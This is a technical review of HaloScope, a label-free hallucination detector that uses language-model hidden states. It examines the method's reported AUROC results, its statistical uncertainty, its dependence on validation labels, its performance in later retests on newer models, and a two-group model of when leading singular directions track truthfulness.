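In three of the eight cases, contrast-consistent search, another label-free method that uses hidden states, came closer to HaloScope but still trailed it by 9 to 14 points.

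On TriviaQA, HaloScope was barely more accurate than methods that compare sampled answers, and its main advantage was not needing the samples. On TruthfulQA, it did much better than those methods. One plausible reason is that a model with a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples, so the samples agree even though they are wrong.

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope with the larger models on two datasets. It reached 80.4% on TruthfulQA and 95.7% on TyDiQA-GP with LLaMA-2-13b-chat, and 82.4% and 81.6% with OPT-13b. Compared with the smaller models, the OPT result on TruthfulQA is 9 points higher, and the other three results are less than two points higher.

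The HaloScope paper also tests the method on two tasks other than question answering, using LLaMA-2-7b. HaloScope scored 79.4% at finding false sentences in generated articles, compared with 73.2% for SelfCheckGPT. It scored 75.8% at finding hallucinations in summaries, compared with 69.9% for SelfCheckGPT.

### Comparison with a supervised probe

To see how much HaloScope loses by guessing its training labels, Du and colleagues trained a classifier on the same answers using their true labels. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, this classifier reached 81.0%, only 2.4 points more than HaloScope.

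On this dataset, HaloScope's guessed labels were almost as useful as true ones for training this kind of classifier. The HaloScope paper calls the supervised result an upper bound, but that result only shows what one classifier learned from about 512 labeled answers. Both classifiers may have fallen well short of what the embeddings contain, and more labels or a better classifier might extract more.

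The gap is also uncertain because the test set is small.

### How much of this could be chance?

If the 204 TruthfulQA test answers divide evenly into 102 hallucinated and 102 truthful ones, AUROC rests on 10,404 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, since one oddly scored answer affects 102 of them. A standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of A, with m hallucinated and n truthful answers, is

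SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the probability that two random hallucinated answers both outrank the same truthful one, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the probability that one hallucinated answer outranks two random truthful ones.

For A = 0.75, this gives a standard error of about 0.034 (3.4 points) on 204 evenly divided test answers and about 0.05 on 100 evenly divided validation answers. The error is usually larger if one group is much smaller than the other.

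HaloScope's 78.6% on TruthfulQA therefore has a 95% range of roughly 72% to 85%. The supervised classifier was tested on the same questions, so the two results share some of their error. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 2.4-point gap would be about 3.2 points. The classifier's true lead could then be nearly 9 points, or HaloScope could be slightly ahead.

A second random split of the data shows this noise directly. Perplexity, the sampling methods and the two prompting methods need no training, so a new split changes their results only by changing the test questions. On TruthfulQA, the score for semantic entropy fell from 62.2% to 56.6%, and the score for asking the model whether its answer was true rose from 51.8% to 56.8%. The root-mean-square change across the eight rival methods was 3.5 points, about what we would expect from the formula.

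On the second split, HaloScope's AUROC fell from 78.6% to 76.4% on TruthfulQA and rose from 94% to about 95% on TyDiQA-GP. Du and colleagues conclude from this split that their results are statistically significant. That conclusion is reasonable for the 16-point lead over semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, but not for the leads of 0.9 and 1.4 points on TriviaQA. These could easily be due to chance, because each AUROC on TriviaQA has a standard error of about 0.9 points, even with 2,490 test questions.

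### Which design choices mattered

HaloScope's performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, performance rose from the first layers to roughly layers 8 to 14, then declined towards the last of the 32 layers. Du and colleagues suggest that early layers are still gathering context, while the last ones specialize in predicting the next word and become overconfident.

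Summing the membership scores from all layers worked much worse than choosing a single layer. AUROC fell from 78.6% to 65.8% on TruthfulQA and from 94.0% to 87.6% on TyDiQA-GP. For OPT-6.7b, the drops were 10 and 11 points. Weak layers apparently add enough unrelated variation to obscure much of the useful signal.

The number of directions, k, also mattered, and a moderate value between 1 and 10 worked best on TruthfulQA. Du and colleagues see this as a sign that a few directions capture most of the difference between hallucinated and truthful answers. Removing the singular-value weights lowered the score by 1.4 points on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, which could easily be due to chance, and by 3.8 points on TyDiQA-GP, where the larger test set makes chance a less likely explanation.

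HaloScope's AUROC doesn't directly measure how well the leading directions separate true answers from false ones, because the trained classifier does better than the plain membership score.

The choice of where in each layer to take embeddings may have benefited from the test labels. Du and colleagues compared embeddings from the attention module, the feedforward network after it, and the output of the whole layer. For OPT-6.7b, they chose the feedforward network, which gave 73.2% on TruthfulQA and 81.0% on TyDiQA-GP. The whole layer's output, which they used for LLaMA-2, gave 69.0% and 75.7% with OPT-6.7b.

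The figures in this comparison are test results that also appear in the main table, and Du and colleagues write that they based their main setup on the comparison. If they had used the layer's output for both models, HaloScope's lead over SelfCheckGPT on TyDiQA-GP with OPT-6.7b would have been 0.4 points instead of 5.7.

### A different labeling rule

Du and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-2-7b-chat tests on two datasets using ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences, instead of BLEURT. HaloScope fell to 74.2% on TruthfulQA and 91.5% on TyDiQA-GP but still outperformed all the other methods tested.

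On TruthfulQA, however, the new labels changed the ranking of the eight competing methods. Semantic entropy dropped from 62.2% to 47.0%, while lexical similarity rose from 55.7% to 67.8% and EigenScore from 51.9% to 67.3%. HaloScope's lead over the best of the eight shrank from 16.5 points to 6.4.

Lexical similarity may have gained because it uses ROUGE-L to compare the sampled answers. This can't be the whole explanation, since EigenScore compares hidden states and gained just as much. HaloScope's stability may come partly from its validation set. If the validation labels also switched to ROUGE-L, its settings could have been tuned to the new labels, while the other methods' settings stayed the same.

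### Fewer unlabeled answers

Unlabeled answers are easy to collect, so it is useful to know how much HaloScope gains from having more of them. Du and colleagues ran HaloScope on random subsets of the 512 unlabeled TruthfulQA answers.

| Unlabeled answers | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 73.3 |
| 200 | 76.1 |
| 300 | 75.6 |
| 400 | 73.0 |
| 500 | 75.5 |
| 512 (all) | 78.6 |

The HaloScope paper concludes that performance drops slightly with fewer answers, but its scores don't rise steadily as answers are added. A collection of 200 did better than one of 400, and the last 12 answers apparently added 3 points. It's hard to see how 12 answers could contain that much new information. Differences between random subsets, the classifier's random starting weights and the choice of settings are more likely causes.

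The 78.6% result is the highest of the six, and the other five average 74.7%. AUROC was also lower when the model wrote its unlabeled answers by random sampling instead of beam search (76.6%) and on the second data split (76.4%). A figure in the mid-seventies is probably a better estimate than 78.6% of what HaloScope would score if rerun on this dataset and model.

### Moving the subspace to another dataset

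A detector is more useful if it works on questions unlike those in its unlabeled collection, so Du and colleagues found the hallucination subspace on one dataset and used it on another. With a subspace from TriviaQA, HaloScope reached 76.3% on TruthfulQA, close to the 78.6% with TruthfulQA's own subspace. They describe this as robust transfer to different data.

Only the subspace moved, however. The procedure was:

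1. Find the top singular directions of the TriviaQA embeddings.
2. Use those directions to compute membership scores for the unlabeled TruthfulQA answers.
3. Turn the scores into pseudo-labels and train a new classifier on the TruthfulQA embeddings.
4. Test that classifier on other TruthfulQA answers.

The classifier was therefore trained on TruthfulQA, the same dataset it was tested on. The experiment shows that the TriviaQA directions give usable pseudo-labels for TruthfulQA, which is evidence that the subspace captures more than one dataset's topics. It doesn't show that a detector trained on trivia answers would recognize repeated misconceptions. Testing that would require training the classifier on TriviaQA too, then applying it to TruthfulQA.

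The result also doesn't show that the shared directions represent truth. Both datasets use the same prompt, with no passage to read. Any property that varies similarly in both sets of answers, such as length or hedging, could produce a shared direction. If that property correlated with correctness in both, the subspace would transfer just as well.

Du and colleagues say that a drastic difference between the unlabeled and test data still affects HaloScope, and they leave training a more robust classifier to future work.

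### What the validation labels decide

Du and colleagues describe HaloScope as needing no extra data collection or human annotations. They train the classifier only on pseudo-labels, but they choose the layer, k and the threshold T using 100 validation answers with true labels. The main table covers eight combinations of model and dataset, which makes 800 labeled answers in total.

BLEURT produced these labels from the datasets' reference answers, so nobody had to mark 800 answers by hand. A company without reference answers to its users' questions would have to check the 100 answers some other way.

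The labels may also have decided the orientation. The 2024 formula fixes it, and Du and colleagues don't mention choosing it. But Zhang and colleagues state in an appendix that they used validation labels to make this "sign choice" in their own version. They also kept whichever trained classifier had the best validation AUROC. Zhang's coauthors include Xuefeng Du, the first author of the HaloScope paper, who now publishes as Sean Du. This doesn't prove that the 2024 experiments chose the orientation this way, but it shows that someone who knows the method well considered the sign choice necessary by 2026.

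Orientation matters more than any other setting. Reversing it swaps all the pseudo-labels, which would lower a detector's AUROC from 78.6% to 21.4%.

Finding the right orientation takes few labels if the score is informative. If the score's true AUROC is 75% when read correctly, the formula above implies that 20 evenly divided labels would give the wrong orientation only about 1% of the time, and 100 labels almost never would. If the true AUROC is only 55%, even 100 labels would give the wrong orientation about one time in five.

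### Picking the best of many settings

LLaMA-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, and Du and colleagues tried ten values of k, so there are 320 combinations of layer and k before counting the thresholds. Comparing them all on 100 answers will favor settings that scored well on those answers by chance.

For example, suppose ten settings each have a true AUROC of 75%, and their errors on the validation set are independent. The best of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring setting would appear to have an AUROC of about 82.5%. With 320 independent settings, that figure would be about 89%. Real settings are scored on the same 100 answers, and neighboring layers give similar scores, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

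This inflation affects the validation result, but Du and colleagues report results on separate test answers, so luck on the validation set doesn't carry over to their figures. The risk is greater for someone who follows the same procedure in practice and has only the 100 labels. They could see a promising AUROC on those answers even if no direction were related to truth.

The validation set is still large enough to avoid a bad layer or the wrong orientation, but too small to fine-tune k. Assuming independent errors, a layer with a true AUROC of 78% will score higher than one with 70% on 100 labeled examples about 87% of the time. If the second layer has 76%, the better layer will score higher only about 62% of the time.

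The layer-summing test, which avoids choosing a layer, scored 12.8 points lower on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat. That gap is a rough estimate of how much the labels helped, and probably an overestimate, because a user without labels could pick a layer near the middle and would often do better than by summing all 32. Two years later, there was still no dependable rule for finding the best layer, and *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes developing principled methods for this as an open challenge.

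### Is it still fair to call the method unsupervised?

Using 100 labels has a good defense. At the rate of the *MUCH* annotators, a person could check 100 short answers in about 17 minutes. HaloScope uses the labels only to choose a few settings, and it trains all 4.2 million of the classifier's weights on pseudo-labels. Many researchers also don't count validation labels as supervision. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, list one version of their detector as unsupervised even though they used a validation set to choose its layer and several other settings.

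The freedom to choose an orientation also can't explain HaloScope's lead in 2024. The competing methods ran with their default settings, and a few had AUROCs below 50%, so reversing their scores would have improved them. The lowest was EigenScore on TruthfulQA with OPT-6.7b, at 41.8%. Reversing it gives 58.2%, still 15 points behind HaloScope.

But someone with 100 labeled answers could also train a small linear probe on them directly, or use them to tune the rival methods. On TruthfulQA, there was one labeled validation answer for every five unlabeled ones, so the labels were a substantial part of the available data. Du and colleagues don't compare HaloScope with a probe trained on just those 100 answers, so we can't tell whether the unlabeled answers added much to what the labels could have provided alone. They also don't compare it with a version whose layer, k, threshold and orientation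 were all fixed in advance, so we can't tell how well HaloScope works with no labels at all.

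## Do the results hold on newer models and in shared tests?

HaloScope's results on newer models are mixed. In the test most similar to the 2024 experiments, its AUROC was 63% to 81% on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In two 2026 papers, it scored only 54% to 61% on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, although supervised probes mostly did well on the same models. The papers used different versions of HaloScope and labeled answers differently, so the lower scores have several possible causes.

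### The test closest to the original

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses HaloScope as a baseline for a new method. The team includes two of HaloScope's three authors, Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li. They kept the 2024 prompt, the BLEURT labels with a cut-off of 0.5, the 25% test share and the 100 validation questions. They say they ran every baseline with its default settings. They replaced two of the four datasets with SciQ (science questions) and NQ Open (questions from Google searches).

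The table compares HaloScope with SAPLMA, the supervised probe of Azaria and Mitchell, and with the best of the nine rival methods from 2024, which include contrast-consistent search.

| Model | Dataset | HaloScope AUROC (%) | Best rival (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 70.6 | 71.4 (perplexity) | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 76.2 | 80.2 (SelfCheckGPT) | 83.7 |
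| Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ | 76.1 | 77.1 (contrast-consistent search) | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ Open | 62.7 | 62.6 (contrast-consistent search) | 62.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 81.3 | 73.7 (asking the model) | 81.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 73.4 | 63.1 (lexical similarity) | 82.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SciQ | 76.6 | 65.9 (semantic entropy) | 81.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | NQ Open | 65.7 | 65.3 (semantic entropy) | 67.9 |

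HaloScope beat all nine competing methods in five of the eight cases, though twice by less than half a point. It trailed the supervised probe by an average of 4 points. Its 81.3% on TruthfulQA is higher than the 78.6% it reached with LLaMA-2-7b-chat in 2024, but its large lead on TruthfulQA disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B.

HaloScope scored lower with the larger model than with the smaller one of the same family in three of four comparisons. It scored 67.4% on TruthfulQA and 60.3% on SciQ with Llama-3.1-70B, and 74.6% and 78.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B.

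Park and colleagues also list HaloScope's results for LLaMA-2-7b-chat, but they copied these from the 2024 paper, so they don't provide a second measurement.

### OpenHalDet: one set of answers for every detector

Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet because papers on hallucination detection use different models, prompts and labels, which makes their scores hard to compare. For each model and dataset, they generate one set of answers and store the token probabilities, the hidden states and five extra sampled answers per question. Every detector uses this same data. GPT-4o-mini labels the answers, and 60% of them go to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing.

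Eight of the benchmark's 17 datasets test question answering, and the others cover tasks such as summarization, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Du and Yixuan Li co-wrote the paper, where they are listed as Sean Du and Sharon Li. The paper doesn't propose its own detector, so its authors had no obvious reason to let HaloScope do badly.

HaloScope nevertheless did much worse than the supervised probe.

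| Model | Question-answering average: HaloScope | Question-answering average: probe | TruthfulQA: HaloScope | TruthfulQA: probe | TriviaQA: HaloScope | TriviaQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.57 | 81.03 | 59.52 | 76.89 | 56.30 | 91.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.89 | 76.04 | 59.52 | 75.15 | 56.30 | 82.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.23 | 80.88 | 60.96 | 85.71 | 59.42 | 85.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.64 | 73.98 | 56.08 | 75.09 | 54.01 | 86.55 |

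Perplexity, which needs no training, averaged 67% to 76% on the same question-answering datasets. Across all 17 datasets, HaloScope ranked last of 17 detectors on both Qwen3 models and 14th on both Llama models. In a smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 54.4% on TruthfulQA and 57.0% on TriviaQA.

In the two Llama rows, HaloScope's scores match to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. This is almost certainly a copying error, because two models write different answers. For those nine datasets, the two rows should count as one result, and we can't tell which model it belongs to.

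The scores may also be slightly too high. Li and colleagues use the test set to decide whether a high or low detector score indicates a hallucination, so an AUROC of 40% is reported as 60%. None of their reported AUROCs is below 50%. On the 154 TruthfulQA test answers from Llama-3.2-3B, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Under this rule, a detector that ranked these answers at random would average about 53.6%, and HaloScope's TruthfulQA AUROCs of 54% to 61% are only slightly better. TriviaQA has nearly 2,000 test answers, so HaloScope's 54% to 59% there is less likely to be luck, but it's still weak.

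HaloScope's best results were on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where it reached 80.5% with Qwen3-8B and 83.9% with Qwen3-14B. These scores are less impressive because simply comparing the wording of sampled answers reached 98.4% on Qwen3-14B. The test set is also small, with 140 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, and a model that solves most of the problems produces few wrong answers to rank.

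HaloScope outscored the supervised probe in one part of the paper, a timing test that used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets. HaloScope averaged 68.5% and the probe 58.3%. The probe trained on 60% of the examples, which is only about 60 labeled answers per dataset. Each test set had about 20 answers, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a probe needs a reasonable number of labels to outscore HaloScope.

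### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tested HaloScope on two such models in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*. They used TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500.

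| Model | Dataset | HaloScope AUROC (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 57.78 | 78.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 55.73 | 86.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 66.24 | 77.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 59.81 | 67.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | TruthfulQA | 58.10 | 69.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | TriviaQA | 56.61 | 48.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 55.16 | 72.62 |
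| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 63.77 | 68.92 |

On Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy scored higher than HaloScope on every dataset except MATH-500. It led by 8 points on TruthfulQA, where HaloScope had led by 16 in 2024.

The probe seems to have scored only 48.8% on TriviaQA because its training failed. When Zhang and colleagues first passed the embeddings through a linear map trained without truth labels, the same kind of probe reached 87.5%. A linear map can't add information, so the original embeddings must already have contained what the probe needed. A low score for one detector is therefore poor evidence that the hidden states contain nothing useful.

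### How the versions differ

None of these tests is an exact replication. Park and colleagues come closest, but they used other models and don't describe their HaloScope run in detail. The 2026 versions differ from the original in more ways.

| | Original (2024) | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Last token | Last token of the answer, after the reasoning trace | Average over the answer's tokens |
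| Layer | Chosen with validation labels | Apparently the layer chosen for their own method | Last layer available in the stored data |
| Singular-value weights | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Classifier | Network with 1,024 hidden units | Network with 512 hidden units | Logistic regression |
| Labels used to choose settings | 100 | 100 | All training labels |
| Source of correctness labels | BLEURT | Qwen3-32B as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
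| Answers that avoid the question | No separate category | Count as hallucinated | Left out |

The version in OpenHalDet trains its final classifier only on pseudo-labels, but it uses true labels to choose those pseudo-labels in two stages. It first tries up to 15 principal components and both orientations, and keeps the combination that best matches the true labels of the training answers. It then tries 17 thresholds for turning the scores into pseudo-labels, trains a temporary classifier for each, and keeps the threshold whose classifier best matches the true labels.

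Logistic regression could lose part of the signal, because the membership score is high at both ends of a direction, while a logistic regression score can only rise or fall along it. Suppose two hallucinated answers lie at −4 and 4 on the leading direction, and two truthful ones lie at −1 and 1. Their squared projections are 16 and 1, so the membership score separates them perfectly. Logistic regression on this direction alone would rank one hallucinated answer above both truthful answers and the other below both, for an AUROC of 50%. The small network in the original can learn to flag both ends.

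### A much higher score for a different task

*SpanUQ* reports far better results for HaloScope, with AUROCs of 77.6% to 83.5% on five models and an average of 82.0%. On Qwen3-14B, it reports an AUROC of 83.4%, compared with the question-answering average of 56.6% in OpenHalDet.

The two figures measure different things. To build the SpanUQ labels, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues at Amazon and Northeastern University split each answer into short claims and had the model respond to the same prompt 20 more times. Without using a reference answer, a judge model then classified each new response as supporting a claim, contradicting it or not mentioning it. For the AUROC, a claim counts as uncertain if at least half of the responses that mention it contradict it.

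These labels measure whether a model's responses agree with each other, so a misconception that recurs in all 20 responses gets a "certain" label. Independent annotators checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources and found that 22.3% of those labeled uncertain were correct and 8.6% of those labeled certain were wrong.

The detector may also differ from the original HaloScope. This version applies principal component analysis followed by logistic regression, which needs labels to train on. If the labels came from the benchmark, the detector is a supervised probe on compressed embeddings. If they were pseudo-labels, it's closer to the 2024 method. Either way, its 82% score measures how well it predicts disagreement between samples, so it can't be compared with the scores for detecting false answers.

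### What could explain the lower scores?

Newer models probably still carry information about truthfulness in their hidden states. The supervised probe averaged 74% to 81% on OpenHalDet's question-answering datasets. MIND, another detector that Li and colleagues trained with true labels, averaged 75% to 78% using only hidden states from the final layer. Signs of truthfulness were therefore still present in that layer, but HaloScope did not detect them.

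Reasoning traces may make detection harder. Zhang and colleagues compared answers from Qwen3-8B with and without a trace and found that including the trace sometimes made detection worse. They suggest that traces vary widely in style, and that this variation can dominate the hidden states. This would be a particular problem for HaloScope, because it looks for the directions of greatest variation. But HaloScope scored just as low on the Llama models in OpenHalDet, which aren't reasoning models, so traces can't be the whole explanation.

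The source of the correctness labels clearly matters. Park and colleagues repeated four of their tests with labels from GPT-4o instead of BLEURT.

| Model | Dataset | HaloScope: BLEURT → GPT-4o | Supervised probe: BLEURT → GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 70.6 → 63.3 | 78.2 → 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ | 76.1 → 66.9 | 77.3 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 81.3 → 63.4 | 81.7 → 67.7 |
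| Qwen-2.5-7B | SciQ | 76.6 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 79.6 |

HaloScope lost 8.5 points on average, and its best result fell by almost 18. This may be because BLEURT scores depend partly on an answer's wording, which hidden states reflect well. The 2024 experiments also used BLEURT, so their scores might have been several points lower with a judge model.

But the supervised probe lost nearly as much as HaloScope, 7 points on average. With GPT-4o labels, the probe led HaloScope by 5 points, compared with 15 to 22 on OpenHalDet's question-answering datasets. A change of labels can explain part of the drop in HaloScope's scores but little of the gap between HaloScope and the probe.

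For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the supervised probe scored 83.7% in the tests of Park and colleagues and 91.7% in OpenHalDet. Perplexity also rose, from 76.3% to 91.0%, while HaloScope fell from 76.2% to 56.3%. Something must have affected HaloScope in particular, because all three scores should have fallen if the new answers and labels had simply made hallucinations harder to detect.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The 56.3% may be the score for Llama-3.2-3B because of the probable copying error, though HaloScope scored below 60% on TriviaQA with every model in OpenHalDet. Li and colleagues also used the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, while Park and colleagues name only the base model. That training could change which properties of an answer vary most.

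The changes to the method are the more likely cause, and the choice of layer is a plausible candidate. In 2024, HaloScope did best in the early-middle layers and worse towards the end. Supervised probes seem less sensitive to the choice of layer. For *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues trained probes on single layers of Qwen3-14B. The AUROC for predicting the paper's uncertainty labels was about 89% to 90% in layers 20 to 26 and still 87% to 88% in the last five of the 40 layers. A late layer could hurt HaloScope much more because, unlike a probe trained with labels, it can't find a useful direction when other properties vary more.

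Averaging over tokens, dropping the weights and using logistic regression could also have contributed. Li and colleagues made all these changes at once, so their results don't show how much each mattered. A shortage of labels for tuning is a less likely cause, since their version used several times as many labels as the original. On TruthfulQA, it had roughly 460 labeled training answers, compared with the original's 100 validation labels in 2024. The layer was the only setting they didn't tune.

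Changes to the method don't fully explain the low scores on Qwen3-8B, though. Zhang and colleagues kept HaloScope's use of the last token and a small network, and it scored 57.8% on TruthfulQA and 55.7% on TriviaQA. OpenHalDet's version scored 61.0% and 59.4% on the same model. The two versions share little besides the principal components, yet both did badly, which suggests that the leading directions in Qwen3-8B may be less related to truth than those in Qwen-2.5-7B.

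Alternatively, both versions may have used a poor layer, or judge labels may have lowered both scores. Running the 2024 code on Qwen3-8B with a full search over layers, once with BLEURT labels and once with judge labels, would help decide between these explanations. None of the four papers includes this test.

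## Under what conditions does the leading direction separate true from false answers?

The leading direction separates true from false answers if truthfulness spreads the embeddings more than any other feature does, and if the collection is large enough to show it. Even then, HaloScope's squared score ranks the answers correctly only if the hallucinated ones lie further from the average. This section uses a simple model with two groups of answers to show how these conditions depend on the hallucination rate π and the distance between the groups. The model's numbers are illustrations, not measurements of a real language model.

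### A model with two groups

Suppose truthful answers scatter around one mean embedding and hallucinated answers around another. Let Δ be the vector from the truthful mean to the hallucinated mean, and ‖Δ‖ its length. Let W be the within-group covariance, which measures how much answers of the same kind vary in each direction.

The average of the whole collection lies on the line between the two means, closer to the larger group. After centering, the truthful mean is at −π‖Δ‖ along this line and the hallucinated mean at (1 − π)‖Δ‖. The distance between the means therefore adds

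(1 − π) · π²‖Δ‖² + π · (1 − π)²‖Δ‖² = π(1 − π)‖Δ‖²

to the variance along Δ and nothing to the variance at right angles to it. The total covariance is

W + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ

which is the same formula that Tran and colleagues used for spectral signatures, with π in place of ε.

Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain the factor π(1 − π) in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*. A covariance matrix can be computed from the differences between all pairs of points, but only pairs with one point from each group carry information about where the group means are. These mixed pairs make up 2π(1 − π) of all pairs, which is 50% at π = 0.5, 32% at π = 0.2 and under 10% at π = 0.05. If hallucinations are rare, nearly all the variation being decomposed is among truthful answers.

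### When another feature varies more

If true answers and false answers each have variance 1 in every direction, their means are ‖Δ‖ = 2 apart, and π = 0.2, then the overall variance along Δ is 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1.64. The variance in every direction at right angles to Δ is 1, so the leading direction is Δ.

Now suppose that the topic or format of the answers has variance 2 along a direction at right angles to Δ. That direction takes the lead. Truthful and hallucinated answers have the same distribution along it, so the membership score falls to an AUROC of 50%. In general, if the within-group variance along Δ is σ² and the other feature has variance λ, the leading direction follows Δ only if

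σ² + π(1 − π)‖Δ‖² > λ

Since π(1 − π) is never more than 1/4, the difference between the group means can add at most ‖Δ‖²/4 to the variance. This maximum is 1 in the example, so a feature with variance above 2 would be the leading direction at every hallucination rate.

The embeddings still contain the information. A supervised probe would choose Δ and reach an AUROC of

Φ(‖Δ‖ / (σ√2)) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 92%

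where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. So a probe can do well on exactly the same embeddings on which the leading direction is useless, which is the pattern in several of the 2026 retests.

Brubaker and Vempala (2008), in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, describe this failure for mixtures in general. Principal component analysis finds the group means if the groups are spherical, but it can fail on "parallel pancakes", two flat groups lying face to face. A plane between them separates the groups perfectly, but the points vary most along the flat sides.

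The Fisher discriminant measures separation as the share of a direction's variance that comes from variation within the true and false groups, so a lower value means better separation. In the example, it is 1/1.64 = 0.61 along Δ and 2/2 = 1, the worst possible value, along the topic direction. Singular value decomposition compares only the denominators, which are the total variances 1.64 and 2. Computing the numerators directly would require knowing which group each answer belongs to.

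The result also depends on scale. If we multiply the topic coordinate by 0.8, its variance drops from 2 to 1.28, Δ is the leading direction again, and the membership score recovers. The best linear probe would stay just as accurate, because adjusting its weights can undo the scaling. Layers of a language model may rescale features in this way, which is one plausible reason HaloScope seems to depend on the choice of layer much more than supervised probes do.

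Rescaling the data until every direction has the same variance prevents any one feature from dominating. Brubaker and Vempala start this way, then give less weight to points far from the center and look for the direction that this reweighting reveals. With HaloScope's 512 TruthfulQA answers in 4,096 dimensions, the rescaling would remove the differences this method needs, because equalizing the variances of fewer points than dimensions generally puts every point at the same distance from the center and from every other point.

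#### A feature that is partly related to truth

In practice, features are rarely exactly orthogonal to truthfulness. If a model makes more mistakes on some topics than on others, the topic direction carries a little information about truthfulness.

For example, let the within-group variance be 1 along a truth axis and 4 along a topic axis, and let the means differ by 2 on the truth axis and 1 on the topic axis. At π = 0.2, the leading direction's topic component is eight times its truth component. The membership score on this direction has an AUROC of 54%, while a supervised probe could reach 93%. A result slightly above chance can therefore come from a direction that mostly tracks topic. The result would also change if the questions changed, because the link between topic and mistakes depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

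### The right direction can still give the wrong ranking

Suppose now that no other feature interferes and the leading direction is exactly Δ. The membership score squares each answer's position on it. Let x_H be the position of a random hallucinated answer and x_T that of a random truthful one. The hallucinated answer gets the higher score if x_H² > x_T², which is the same as

(x_H − x_T)(x_H + x_T) > 0

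so the difference and the sum must have the same sign. If both groups follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, the difference and the sum are independent. The difference is positive with probability Φ(a) and the sum with probability Φ(b), where

a = ‖Δ‖ / (σ√2) and b = (1 − 2π)a

The AUROC of the squared score is therefore

Φ(a)Φ(b) + (1 − Φ(a))(1 − Φ(b))

Φ(a) is the AUROC of the signed projection, meaning the position on the line without squaring, read in the right direction. Φ(b) shows how much of that survives the squaring. With ‖Δ‖ = 2 and σ = 1, the formula gives these results:

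| Hallucination rate π | Variance along Δ | AUROC of the squared score | AUROC of the signed projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.19 | 84% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 81% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 1.64 | 75% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 1.84 | 68% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 50% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 1.84 | 32% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 25% | 92% |

When half the answers are false (π = 0.5), the means of the true and false groups are equally far from the overall average, so the squared score does no better than chance, however far apart the groups are. Above 0.5, truthful answers are the minority and lie further from the average, so a high score indicates a truthful answer. If high scores are still taken to indicate false answers, moving the groups further apart pushes the AUROC toward 0%.

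In their labeled sample, Valjakka and colleagues found hallucination rates on both sides of this point, including 30% on TriviaQA and 72% on HotpotQA. With the example's distance between groups, the squared score would have an AUROC of 68% at the TriviaQA rate and 30% at the HotpotQA rate. Someone who set the orientation on trivia questions and kept it for harder ones would mostly flag correct answers.

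#### Opposite demands on π

The table also shows that the squared score works best when hallucinations are rare, but the variance along Δ is then smallest, so another feature can more easily determine the leading direction. If a competing feature has variance 1.5, the leading direction follows Δ only when π is between about 0.15 and 0.85. Below 0.15, the score is at chance because it uses the wrong direction. Just above 0.15, its AUROC is 79%, and it falls to 50% at π = 0.5.

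A moderately small π is therefore favorable, and Du and colleagues expect π to be moderately small in practice. How small π can be depends on the competing features, and how large it can be depends on the squaring.

#### What clustering theory covers

Statisticians have studied this two-group problem using spectral clustering, which projects data onto their leading singular directions and then groups the projected points. Löffler, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Optimality of Spectral Clustering in the Gaussian Mixture Model*, prove that this method makes about as few mistakes as any method can. Their result requires Gaussian groups that vary equally in all directions, contain similar numbers of points and lie far apart, and a dimension that isn't much larger than the total number of points. Under these conditions, the share of misplaced points shrinks roughly like exp(−‖Δ‖²/(8σ²)).

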